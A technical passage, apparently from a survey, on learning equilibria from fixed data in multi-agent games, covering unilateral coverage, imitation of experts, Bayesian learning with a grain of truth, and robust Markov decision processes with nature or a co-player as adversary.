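The best compromise is for both players to randomise equally between their two actions. In either game, each player can then do 0.125 worse than the value of the game. The sum of the two players' shortfalls, called the Nash gap, is 0.25, and no learner can get it below that in both games. More data would help only if it included the missing combination, which is a one-sided deviation from equilibrium in both games.

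Cui and Du also prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient. With $n$ samples, their algorithm's Nash gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. No weaker condition is sufficient in general, although a learner can sometimes succeed with weaker coverage if it knows something else about the game. For example, if it knew that no payoff exceeded 0.75, it could rule out game 2.

In a one-shot game where each player has ten actions and neither randomises at equilibrium, unilateral coverage requires 19 of the 100 action pairs. In rock-paper-scissors it requires all nine, but equilibrium play generates them because both players randomise over all three actions.

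If player 2 always follows $\nu^*$, player 1 faces an ordinary MDP, and unilateral coverage requires data on every policy in it. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, describe this as unilateral coverage reducing to uniform coverage once one player's policy is fixed. A single agent in the same MDP would need data on only one good policy.

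### Copying an expert perfectly

Developers often have no record of rewards, only examples of experts at work. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, consider a learner that imitates an expert coordinator, such as a navigation app that copies its earlier version's recommendations. They ask how well the new version works if drivers follow its recommendations, and whether drivers have a reason to ignore them.

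Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be the return of agent $i$ when everyone follows the recommendations $\sigma$, and $J_i(\sigma, \phi_i)$ its return when it alone deviates according to some rule $\phi_i$. The value gap between the expert $\sigma_E$ and the learner $\sigma$ is

$$\max_i \, \big[J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big].$$

Regret here means the largest incentive any agent has to deviate,

$$R(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i} \big[J_i(\sigma, \phi_i) - J_i(\sigma)\big],$$

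and the regret gap is $R(\sigma) - R(\sigma_E)$. With a single agent the two gaps are equal, because deviating just means choosing another policy, and the best alternative is the same whether the agent started from the expert's policy or the learner's.

With several agents, they can differ greatly. Tang and colleagues construct an $H$-step game in which two players share all rewards. At the start, the expert tells both players to take action 1, which leads down a path with no reward. If player 1 takes action 2 instead, the game reaches a junction. The expert would tell both players to take action 3 there, but players who follow the expert never reach the junction, so the data don't include this recommendation. The learner copies everything in the data perfectly and happens to recommend action 1 at the junction. If player 2 obeys and player 1 takes action 2 again, they enter a path with a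 reward of 1 at each of $H - 2$ steps. Under the expert's recommendations, no deviation by one player could have led to that path.

The learner visits the same states and takes the same actions as the expert, so its value gap is zero for any reward function. But its regret gap is $H - 2$, or 98 in a game of 100 steps. Like policy regret, the regret gap depends on how other players would have behaved in situations that never arose.

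This example shows that the learner's recommendations are not an equilibrium, but the players share their rewards, so the deviation benefits both of them. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) constructs a zero-sum game, in which the deviation hurts the other player. Even if the learner has unlimited data and knows all the transition probabilities, the Nash gap in this game is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Knowing the transitions would help in the game that Tang and colleagues use, because the learner could steer play back towards states the expert had visited, but it does not help in the zero-sum game.

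Practising in the environment is not enough either, because it shows the learner where actions lead but not what the expert would have done there. Tang and colleagues show that ordinary copying works if the expert spends at least a fraction $\beta$ of its time in every state, but the bound on the regret gap is proportional to $1/\beta$. A state that takes up a thousandth of the expert's time could therefore multiply the effect of copying errors by a thousand. Their algorithm MALICE removes this factor by giving more weight to errors in states that a deviating agent would visit often. Another algorithm, BLADES, queries the expert in the states that deviations reach. Both algorithms consider every possible deviation in turn, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states.

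### Moves that only work against a copy

The simplest way to imitate is behaviour cloning, in which the learner chooses each action as often as the expert did in the same state. Freihaut and colleagues bound its Nash gap in two-player zero-sum games. With $N$ recorded games, the bound is proportional to $C/\sqrt{N}$, where

$$C = \max_{\mu \in \mathrm{br}(\hat\nu)} \max_s \frac{d^{\mu,\nu^E}(s)}{d^{\mu^E,\nu^E}(s)} + \max_{\nu \in \mathrm{br}(\hat\mu)} \max_s \frac{d^{\mu^E,\nu}(s)}{d^{\mu^E,\nu^E}(s)}.$$

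Here $(\mu^E, \nu^E)$ is the experts' equilibrium, $(\hat\mu, \hat\nu)$ is the learner's imitation of it, and $\mathrm{br}$ is the set of best responses. The deviation concentrability coefficient $C$ measures how much more often a best-responding opponent visits a state than the experts did. If $C$ is ten times larger, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many games.

This formula formalizes the moving-target argument. The data must include the states that a best response to the learned policy visits, and the learned policy depends on the data.

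Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* that data covering only best responses to the expert are not enough, even though the learned policy gets closer to the expert's with more data. Their proof uses a game with three states. Player 2 moves first and chooses one of two rooms. In the quiet room, both players get 0. In the other, they play matching pennies. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and gets a small bonus $\Delta$ if both show heads. If both play well there, player 1 wins $\Delta/(4+\Delta)$ on average. Player 2 therefore always chooses the quiet room at equilibrium, so the data contain no examples of how the expert plays in the other room.

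A learner that always showed heads in that room would lose 1 every time to an opponent who went in and showed tails. With these exact payoffs, player 1 could guarantee at least 0 on average by tossing a fair coin. But a small change removes this safe option. Suppose player 1 has two actions in the room, one of which wins 0.5 and the other loses 1, whatever player 2 does. The expert knows which is which, so player 2 still stays out. A learner that has never seen the room can only guess. If it picks each action with equal probability, it loses 0.25 on average, and any other mixture loses more if it favours the bad action.

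Entering the room is never a best response to the expert, since player 2 loses 0.5 by doing so. Freihaut and colleagues call such a deviation irrational, because an equilibrium policy would punish it. Against the copy, however, entering is player 2's best move. Dubious gambits in chess pose the same problem. They rarely appear in grandmasters' games because grandmasters can refute them, so someone who has only memorised those games may not know how to refute them. Opponents have also beaten superhuman Go programs with play that would fail against a decent amateur, as a later section describes.

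The relevant coefficient is therefore $C_{\max}$, the largest value of the ratio over best responses to every policy the learner might learn. Freihaut and colleagues prove that some games require at least on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ samples to reach a Nash gap of order $\varepsilon$. If the experts enter the room in one game out of a thousand, $C_{\max}$ is about 1,000. If they never enter it, $C_{\max}$ is infinite, and every method of learning from the fixed data has a gap of at least $(H-1)/60$ in some game of $H$ steps. Behaviour cloning already achieves the best possible dependence on $\varepsilon$, so a better way of imitating the same data could improve on it only in other respects.

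### Asking the expert

A learner can avoid the coverage condition if it can ask the expert what to do in states it chooses. The May 2025 paper by Freihaut and colleagues gives two ways of doing this. MAIL-BRO assumes a procedure that computes a best response to the current learned policy, and queries the expert in the states that response leads to. MURMAIL replaces this procedure with an opponent trained to seek out states where the learned policy differs most from the expert's. Both methods adjust where they query as the learned policy changes. If $\varepsilon$ is the permitted gap, the number of queries grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for MAIL-BRO and $\varepsilon^{-8}$ for MURMAIL, so halving the gap requires 16 times as many queries with MAIL-BRO and 256 times as many with MURMAIL.

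The October paper's algorithm, MAIL-WARM, needs only four times as many, because it gathers all its data before it starts copying the expert. It has one player follow the expert while the other learns to reach each state at each step as often as possible, then swaps their roles. It can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because they add little to the gap. For the rest, the data include each combination of state and action often enough to keep the ratio below $2SAH$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. Behaviour cloning on these data then works whatever best response the opponent finds.

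Freihaut and colleagues tested this on a three-by-three grid, with 72 states, where two players race to a corner and the first to arrive wins 1 from the other. Behaviour cloning from recorded equilibrium play stayed exploitable however much data it received, although it did better when the recordings mixed several equilibria and so covered more of the grid. The policies from MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM became less exploitable with more queries, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL. The May paper found that behaviour cloning can be more efficient than MURMAIL when coverage is good.

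In the grid game, the expert was a program that had solved the game completely, so it had a correct answer in every state. A human expert might be much less reliable in positions that good players never reach.

### States that resemble each other

These lower bounds assume that states are unrelated, so a policy learns nothing about a state it hasn't seen. This is a strong version of the premise that learned behaviour is unreliable away from the data. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a model that describes each combination of state and action by a list of numerical features. For example, an unseen position in noughts and crosses may be the mirror image of one in the data, and suitable features would have the same values for both.

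They prove a bound for behaviour cloning that replaces $C_{\max}$ with a feature-level coefficient. This coefficient is never larger than $C_{\max}$ and can be much smaller. If every state and action had identical features, it would equal 1 even when $C_{\max}$ was infinite, but a policy based on those features could not distinguish good actions from bad ones. The features must separate situations that call for different play and group those that call for the same play, and a designer can't easily check this for states that nobody has visited.

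Viano and colleagues also trained neural networks on Connect Four and noughts and crosses with a method that can query the expert. This method clearly outperformed behaviour cloning, so the networks' ability to generalise did not make up for the data that behaviour cloning lacked.

### When a small copying error stays small

Real copies are never exact, and Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study what a measured copying error implies about the Nash gap, which they define as the most any one player could gain by deviating. If the experts visit every state, a learner that exactly matches how often they visit each state and take each action there has recovered the equilibrium. Matching only how often they visit each state is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, the copy visits all three states as often as the experts do but gets −1 per step, while the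 experts average 2/3.

When the matching error is small, its relationship to the Nash gap is hard even to compute. Bergerault and colleagues prove that finding the smallest possible Nash gap for a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, for which no efficient method is known. This is true even if the rules and payoffs are all known.

They do obtain a simple guarantee when each expert's policy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response to anything the others might do. Defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is an example. With $n$ players and an average error of $\varepsilon$ in the action probabilities, the Nash gap is at most

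$$\frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The moving-target argument does not apply here, because the best response stays the same when the policy changes. An opponent cannot do better than the expert's policy, which leads to states in the data. The bound is still demanding, since for two players and a discount factor of 0.9 it equals $400\varepsilon$, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 requires an error of at most 0.0025.

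For other games, they add a term $\delta(\varepsilon)$ to the numerator to account for how far a best response can move when the others' policies change by $\varepsilon$. This can make the bound useless when a small policy change makes the best response jump. Take repeated rock-paper-scissors with the same discount factor and a copy that plays one action 34% of the time and the others 33% each. A best-responding opponent wins 0.01 per throw, or 0.1 in total. But that opponent always plays the same action, which is far from uniform play, so the formula gives a bound of more than 130 in a game where nobody can lose more than 10. A large jump in the opponent's behaviour matters much more if it leads to states where the policy is untrained, which can't happen here because the game has only one state.

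### Beliefs can lack coverage too

Some learners start with a prior over their opponent's strategies and revise it during play. The prior takes the place of the dataset, and it must give some probability to the opponent's actual strategy.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study players of an infinitely repeated game who know their own payoffs, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the best strategy given those beliefs. They prove that if each player's beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use, the players eventually predict the course of play accurately and play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The compatibility condition, called absolute continuity, requires each player to give positive probability to anything that has positive probability in reality. A simple way to satisfy it is for each player to place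 a small positive probability, called a grain of truth, on the opponent's true strategy.

Suppose a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma thinks there is a 1% chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat and a 99% chance that the opponent tosses a coin in every round. If the opponent does play tit-for-tat, each round doubles the odds in its favour, because the observed move was certain under tit-for-tat but had only a 50% chance under the coin toss. After 14 rounds, the player is more than 99% sure that the opponent plays tit-for-tat. If the player had initially given tit-for-tat a probability of zero, it would have stayed at zero however many rounds they played.

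This condition is closely related to coverage. A prior that puts 1% on the true strategy gives every possible course of play at least 1% of its true probability, so the ratio of true to believed probability is at most 100. Good coverage similarly keeps the ratio of needed to available data finite. Both conditions also leave a similar gap, because the players learn to predict what will happen but not necessarily what would have happened if they had acted differently. Someone who always cooperates with tit-for-tat never finds out how it responds to a defection.

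The equilibrium players reach also depends on how much they care about the future. According to *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015), learners who care only about the current round converge to an equilibrium of the one-round game, but very patient learners may not. Convergence does not require absolute continuity, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (1995) gives a weaker condition that is necessary and sufficient.

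The more serious difficulty is that players may not be able to have such beliefs at all. In 1997, the economist John Nachbar showed that the assumptions conflict in many repeated games. If players' priors cover a suitably varied set of strategies, and the players can learn to predict any strategy in that set, their own optimal strategies tend to lie outside it. Each player's prior then leaves out the strategy the other is using.

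In matching pennies, if Ann's optimal strategy never randomises, her prior must give zero probability to the strategy for Bob that beats her every round. Such a strategy exists because the history of play determines her next move, so Bob can anticipate it. If her prior gave that strategy any positive probability, she would eventually predict Bob's next move almost with certainty when playing against it. She could then win the next round by changing her own move, and she would risk nothing because she was already losing every round. Her original strategy therefore wouldn't have been optimal.

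*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that the conflict is not absolute by constructing a large class of strategies that provides a grain of truth for players who reason about one another. The construction relies on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It avoids the contradiction because a non-random optimal strategy may still lie outside the class. The strategies are computable only in the limit, meaning that a program can approach the right answer, but there may be no way to tell when it has reached it.

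A policy with memory that has trained against a population of opponents is in a similar position to Ann. If it has learned to recognise each of them during a long match and respond well, an opponent that beats it in every round can't be one of them. This may be part of why Lanctot and colleagues found that newly trained opponents won more from the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs than the toughest opponent in the pool did.

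### Is the target fixed after all?

A good objection to the moving-target argument is that unilateral coverage depends on an equilibrium, which is a property of the game and doesn't change when the agent's policy does. A dataset with unilateral coverage therefore contains enough information to find an equilibrium policy, whatever policies the agent tries along the way.

For two-player zero-sum games, the objection is right. When there are several equilibria, coverage around any one of them is enough. Fixing the target in advance can even be more efficient, since MAIL-WARM, which does this, has a better guarantee than the algorithms that repeatedly look for weaknesses in the current policy. The target changes only for an agent that collects data suited to its current policy, as the chess program did when it retrained on one opening at a time.

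The fixed target is still large. In a ten-step game, for example, both players might choose among three actions at each step, with every combination leading to a different state. If neither player randomises at equilibrium, equilibrium play follows a single path. If one player may deviate freely while the other keeps to the equilibrium, there are $3^{10}$ possible paths. Unilateral coverage requires these paths for each player, and the equilibrium path appears in both sets, so the total is $2 \times 3^{10} - 1 = 118{,}097$. That is a tiny share of the game's $3^{20}$ paths, about 3.5 billion, but far more than the single path that equilibrium play would record.

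A designer also has to know the equilibrium to identify these paths. MAIL-WARM avoids this requirement by querying an expert who already plays the equilibrium. Without such an expert, the designer has to either cover all 3.5 billion paths or search for the equilibrium through play. During that search, each new policy changes which deviations are profitable, so the paths that training must cover keep changing too.

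Outside zero-sum games, the objection is weaker because the choice of equilibrium matters. Chicken has one equilibrium where the first driver stays on course and the second swerves, and another where they do the opposite. Data on the first equilibrium and all one-sided deviations from it include three of the four outcomes. The missing outcome is the other equilibrium, so a driver who learned from these data would not have seen the outcome the other driver may expect.

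An agent may also do better by not playing an equilibrium of the one-shot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it does better to cooperate with a co-player that copies its policy. Data on mutual defection and every one-sided deviation from it would not reveal this. To discover the copying, the agent needs data on how the co-player responds to different policies, including ones that look like mistakes against any fixed opponent.

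## Robust Markov decision processes as games against nature

Nobody can collect data on how others would respond to every possible policy, but a designer can set limits on what might happen and choose the policy with the best worst case within them. A robust MDP does this for decisions over time. It replaces the single known set of transition probabilities with a collection $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones, and nature, an imagined player, picks the member that hurts the agent most. Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui laid the foundations in two 2005 papers. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, surveys the field that grew from them.

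The objective is the fixed-set objective applied to transition probabilities:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Trying every policy against every member of $\mathcal{P}$ would take far too long. The robust Bellman equation breaks the problem into one small problem per state:

$$u(s) = \max_{\phi} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_a \phi(a) \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\, u(s') \Big]$$

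Here $u(s)$ is the return that the agent can guarantee from state $s$, $\phi$ gives its action probabilities in that state, and $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains the transition probabilities that nature may choose there. Without the minimum, this would be the standard equation for an MDP. We can solve it by starting from any guess for $u$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, since each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$.

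Nature's choice is often easy to compute. Suppose an action leads to states worth 0, 5 and 10, and each of the three probabilities can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5. Nature first gives every state its minimum of 0.2, which leaves 0.4 to distribute. It adds 0.3 to the worst state, reaching the limit of 0.5, and the remaining 0.1 to the middle one. The action's worst-case value is therefore 3.5, compared with 5 if the three states were equally likely.

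### What nature can see

The equation requires nature's choices in different states to be independent, a property called rectangularity. In a state-rectangular set, nature chooses separately for each state. In a state-action-rectangular set, it also chooses separately for each action within a state, which amounts to seeing the agent's action before choosing.

Matching pennies shows how much this matters. The agent and nature each choose heads or tails, and the agent gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If nature sees the agent's choice, it picks the other side and the value is 0. Now suppose it doesn't see the choice. If the agent plays heads with probability $x$ and nature with probability $q$, they match with probability

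$$xq + (1-x)(1-q).$$

Nature does best by always showing the side that the agent plays less often, which leaves the agent with $\min(x, 1-x)$. The agent maximizes this by playing each side half the time, so the value is 1/2.

Nature knows $x$ in both versions. An agent that always plays heads gets 0 even when its actions are hidden, because nature can infer them from its policy. So the agent has to randomise in the second version. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) gives an equivalent example. Randomising never helps against a nature that sees the agent's actions.

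Whether nature sees the agent's action matters less when nature has less freedom. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, the agent chooses between two actions, and nature chooses a probability p between 0.1 and 0.9. The first action yields 100 with probability p and 50 otherwise, while the second yields 100 with probability 1 − p and 50 otherwise. The agent can guarantee an expected reward of 75 if its action is hidden and 55 if nature sees it.

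The right version depends on the situation. Wang and colleagues discuss a shop that orders stock before it knows the day's demand. If nature could see the order, it could make demand low after every large order and high after every small one. Customers don't know what the shop ordered, so a state-rectangular set models demand better and leads to less cautious orders.

### Fixed nature and changing nature

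Iyengar also distinguished static from dynamic uncertainty. Under static uncertainty, nature must make the same choice whenever the agent returns to a state, while under dynamic uncertainty it can choose again at every visit. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, while wind changes from moment to moment.

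Dynamic nature has more options than static nature, and a nature that remembers the whole history has still more. But if the set is rectangular, neither can do more harm than static nature against a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state. Li and Shapiro argue that once the policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the permitted transition probabilities and its reward is the agent's loss. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that ignores history and, with discounted returns, one that also ignores time.

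The answer can change if the agent's policy has memory. Wang and colleagues work through 36 combinations of assumptions. The agent and nature can each base their choices on the whole history, on the current state and time, or on the current state alone. The other assumptions concern rectangularity, whether the agent can randomise, and whether nature's set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The table shows for which combinations the robust Bellman equation gives the right value.

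| Assumptions | Nature has at least as much memory as the agent | The agent has more memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nature chooses for each state and action | Correct | Correct |
| Nature chooses for each state, convex set, agent can randomise | Correct | Correct |
| Nature chooses for each state, non-convex set, agent can randomise | Correct | Can fail if nature is static |
| Nature chooses for each state, agent can't randomise | Correct | Can fail |

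The failures all occur because the agent could learn something about nature's choice and use it later. Suppose the agent plays matching pennies repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.99, so that matching every time gives a return of 100. Nature must pick one side at the start and show it in every round. The Bellman equation lets nature choose again in each round and gives a value of 50. But the agent can guess in the first round, see which side nature shows, and play that side from then on, for an expected return of 99.5.

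Making nature's set convex removes this advantage. Nature can then pick a fair coin and toss it in every round, so the agent has nothing useful to learn and the value is 50 again. Li and Shapiro give an intermediate case, in which nature's coin must favour one side by at least three to one. The agent can guarantee 1/2 in the first round, but 3/4 in a round where it knows which side the coin favours.

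An agent that can't randomise can gain from memory even if the set is convex. The Bellman equation gives it a value of 0, because nature can anticipate its choice in every round. But if nature has to use the same coin in every round, the agent can alternate between heads and tails. It then matches about half the time whatever the coin is, for a return of about 50.

Wang and colleagues also describe a general policy for exploiting static nature. It tries every action in every state repeatedly, estimates the transition probabilities, and then acts as if the estimates were correct. If every state can be reached from every other under all permitted probabilities, the policy's average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the discount factor approaches 1. With a discount factor of 0.9999, which gives an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, the policy explores for the first 100 steps.

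Such a policy would be dangerous against a co-player who can change. In matching pennies, an opponent could show heads in the first round and tails after that. The agent that learned from the first round would keep playing heads and earn 0.5 in total instead of 99.5. An agent that randomised equally throughout would still earn 50. So a guarantee that assumes static nature also holds against adaptive co-players if the policy is stationary, but may not if the policy learns.

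The equivalence of static and dynamic nature also depends on the agent seeing the whole state. Bovy and colleagues show that when the agent sees only part of the state, as in poker, static and dynamic nature can lead to different values, and whether nature or the agent moves first can also matter.

### Putting a co-player in nature's place

Fixing the co-player's policy $\sigma$ in a Markov game gives the agent an ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities depend on $\sigma$. Letting $\sigma(\cdot \mid s)$ vary freely in each state gives the uncertainty set of a robust MDP, with the co-player in the role of nature. The set is state-rectangular because the co-player's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another, and it is convex because the co-player can randomise. It isn't state-action-rectangular if the co-player and the agent move at the same time, since the co-player's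 probabilities must be the same whatever the agent does. If the co-player moves second and sees the agent's move, as in chess, it can choose separately for each action, which makes the set state-action-rectangular.

The co-player's action can also change the agent's reward, whereas in a robust MDP the reward function is known. Li and Shapiro extend the theory to uncertain rewards, but with known transitions, and a co-player affects both. If nature chose rewards and transitions separately, it would be too powerful, because it could combine the reward from one of the co-player's actions with the transition from another. One solution is to record both players' actions in the next state and give the reward there, so that the transition probabilities also determine the rewards. Dividing the reward by $\gamma$ makes up for the delay.

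If the co-player can do anything, the robust Bellman equation becomes the one Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for zero-sum Markov games, and its solution is the agent's security value. A designer who knows more about the co-player can use a smaller uncertainty set, for example by limiting how often the co-player takes each action in each state. A later section covers protection against a limited range of behaviour, including sets centred on equilibrium play.

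The guarantee for such a set covers more than co-players with fixed habits. Let $\pi$ be the policy that solves the robust Bellman equation. In every state, its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state is at least $u(s)$, whatever permitted probabilities the co-player uses. Applying this to the first step, then the second and so on shows that after $n$ steps

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] + \gamma^n\, \mathbb{E}[u(s_n)] \;\ge\; u(s_0).$$

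The second term vanishes as $n$ grows, so the expected return is at least $u(s_0)$. This argument holds however the co-player chose those probabilities, even if it knows the policy, remembers every earlier move, or is still learning.

Suppose the co-player in repeated matching pennies shows heads with a probability between 60% and 80% in each round. The agent's best policy is to play heads every time, which guarantees a return of 60. The guarantee still holds if the co-player notices this and drops to 60% for the rest of the game. It also holds if the co-player has a hidden mood that makes it show heads 60% of the time on bad days and 80% on good ones, because averaging over the agent's uncertainty about the mood gives a probability that is still within the permitted range.

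In terms of the response map, the result is

$$J(\pi, \rho(\pi)) \;\ge\; \min_{\sigma \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, \sigma) \quad \text{if } \rho(\pi) \in \mathcal{U},$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of permitted behaviours. This is how a robust MDP can provide strategic robustness without any model of what the co-player wants.

### When the co-player leaves the set

The guarantee requires $\rho(\pi)$ to lie in $\mathcal{U}$. If the co-player in the last example realises that the agent always plays heads and starts showing tails every time, the agent earns nothing, whereas playing heads and tails with equal probability would have guaranteed 50.

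The guarantee applies to each episode separately, so it still holds if the co-player adapts between episodes but stays in the set. However, designers usually base the set on recorded behaviour, which was a response to an earlier policy. Suppose the range of 60% to 80% came from such records, and the co-player responds to the new policy by showing heads only 20% to 40% of the time. The agent was supposed to earn at least 60 but now earns at most 40. If the designer moves the range and retrains, the agent switches to tails, and the co-player can switch again, making the new range wrong too.

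Wang and colleagues suggest using robust MDPs for a strategic problem of this kind. Suppose an agent learns to bid for advertising space in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and then has to bid in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones, so competitors have reason to change their bids and to study the agent's past ones. Modelling this would be very hard, so Wang and colleagues propose a history-dependent nature as a tractable approximation. This is reasonable if the designer has an independent way to bound the competitors' new behaviour. Data from the second-price auctions can't provide the bound, because competitors had no reason to behave that way in them.

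### Co-players with aims of their own

A robust policy can meet its guarantee and still be a poor choice. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if the uncertainty set includes everything the co-player might do, the worst case is constant defection. The robust policy is then to defect too, which guarantees a payoff of 1 per round, even if the co-player is playing tit-for-tat and would reward cooperation.

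Suilen and colleagues also describe an optimistic version, in which nature helps the agent and the minimum in the Bellman equation becomes a maximum. In the prisoner's dilemma, the optimistic value is 5 per round. With a co-player that has its own aims, the agent can get between the pessimistic value of 1 and the optimistic value of 5, but knowing this range helps very little in choosing an action.

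A robust MDP can do much better if the designer builds in how the co-player responds. Suppose the state records the agent's last action, and the designer knows that the co-player copies that action at least 90% of the time. In the worst case, the co-player cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and never after defection. Constant cooperation then guarantees 2.7 per round after the first, compared with 1 for constant defection and an average of 2.3 for alternating between the two. A sufficiently patient agent therefore cooperates. The uncertainty set still contains a range of behaviours, but all of them reward cooperation. The designer has to know in advance how the co-player responds, because a robust MDP cannot derive this from the co-player's interests.

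### Correlated behaviour and overcaution

Rectangularity lets nature choose the worst transition probabilities in every state at once. Real co-players are often more consistent, or behave badly only occasionally. Suppose a driver has to pass ten junctions, and at each one another driver gives way with probability 0.9 when paying attention and 0.5 when distracted. If the others are distracted at no more than one junction, the chance of passing all ten without stopping is at least $0.9^9 \times 0.5$, or 19%. A rectangular set allows distraction at all ten, which lowers the worst case to $0.5^{10}$, or 0.1%. A designer who relied on the second figure might well choose a long detour.

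Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, raise the same problem in medicine. A patient's genes can affect how an illness develops at every stage, so errors in the estimated transition probabilities are correlated. They build each transition probability from a small number of shared factors, and nature chooses the factors instead of the probabilities. If nature chooses each factor independently, the best policy can still be computed efficiently. In two examples, this policy earned more reward than the policy from a state-rectangular set, both under the estimated probabilities and in the worst case.

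For general sets without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a single policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for all large problems. This affects a natural way to model co-players, which is to list a few types, such as a cautious driver and an aggressive one, and assume that the co-player is one of them throughout. Suilen and colleagues call this a multi-environment MDP. Nature picks one environment at the start and keeps it, so the best policy may need both memory and randomisation. Such a policy can learn which type it faces, as the agent did in matching pennies with a fixed side, but a co-player who pretends to be cautious at first could exploit this.

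### Does nature's knowledge make the model strategic?

In a robust MDP, nature chooses the most harmful response to the agent's policy. This already makes it a strategic model of a zero-sum game if the uncertainty set contains everything the opponent can do.

In other cases, the value is the same whether nature chooses before or after the agent commits to a policy. Wang and colleagues prove this for convex sets when the agent can randomise, assuming state-rectangularity and a mild technical condition. In matching pennies, nature can choose a fair coin without knowing the agent's policy, and no policy will earn more than 1/2 per round. In the version with 60% to 80% heads, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time limits every policy to a return of 60. Knowing the policy helps nature only when the agent has chosen a poor one, such as always playing heads against an unrestricted nature.

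By contrast, when a co-player copies the agent's policy in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent benefits from cooperating only because the co-player knows that policy. Nature's knowledge of the policy gives the agent a reason to avoid exploitable policies, but not to choose a policy in order to get a friendlier response.

### Uncertain dynamics and strategic play together

Sometimes the physical world is uncertain and the co-players are strategic. When two cars approach a narrow, icy crossing, neither driver knows how slippery the road is, and each must anticipate the other. A driver who treats both the ice and the other driver as nature assumes that the other driver wants a crash.

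A distributionally robust Markov game keeps the two apart. Each agent $i$ has its own uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}_i$ for the transition probabilities, and it evaluates a set of policies $\pi$, one per agent, by its worst case:

$$V_i(\pi) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_i} \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\Big[\sum_{t} r_i(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ now includes everyone's actions. In a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its own $V_i$ by changing only its own policy. The uncertainty sets deal with the ice, and the equilibrium deals with the other driver.

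The guarantee is strongest when the opponent and nature are on the same side. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, study a two-player game in which both the opponent and nature minimise the first player's reward. They define its value as

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, \nu, P),$$

where $\nu$ is the opponent's policy, and prove that the order of $\pi$ and $\nu$ makes no difference. The first player has a policy that earns at least this much against every opponent and all permitted transition probabilities at once. Their learning algorithm approaches this value even if the opponent changes its policy after every episode, with total regret that grows as the square root of the number of episodes. But the benchmark is only what the player could guarantee. As with external regret, it doesn't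 count what a different policy might have led the opponent to do.

This result needs an extra assumption because the agent practises under one set of transition probabilities but has to prepare for others, which may lead to states it never reaches while practising. Lu and colleagues construct single-agent cases in which any learner loses on the order of $\rho H$ per episode, where $\rho$ is the radius of the uncertainty set and $H$ the number of steps, and this loss never shrinks. They avoid the problem by assuming that there is a state in which the agent can't guarantee any reward, such as one where a robot has broken down for good. Nature's worst choice is then to shift probability to that state, so the agent doesn't need to know what would happen in other states it has never seen.

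If each player instead worries about its own worst case, even a zero-sum game stops being zero-sum. Suppose a coin decides which player wins 1 from the other, and the players know only that each one's chance of winning is between 0.4 and 0.6. Each player's worst case is to win 40% of the time and lose 0.2 on average. The two worst cases add up to −0.4 instead of 0, since each player assumes that the coin favours the other. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, Roch and Wang (2026) explain that Shapley's approach to finding an equilibrium fails for this reason. They also show that when players care about their average reward over an unlimited time, a game may have no robust equilibrium in stationary policies. They prove that one exists if, for example, every state remains reachable from every other whatever the players and nature do.

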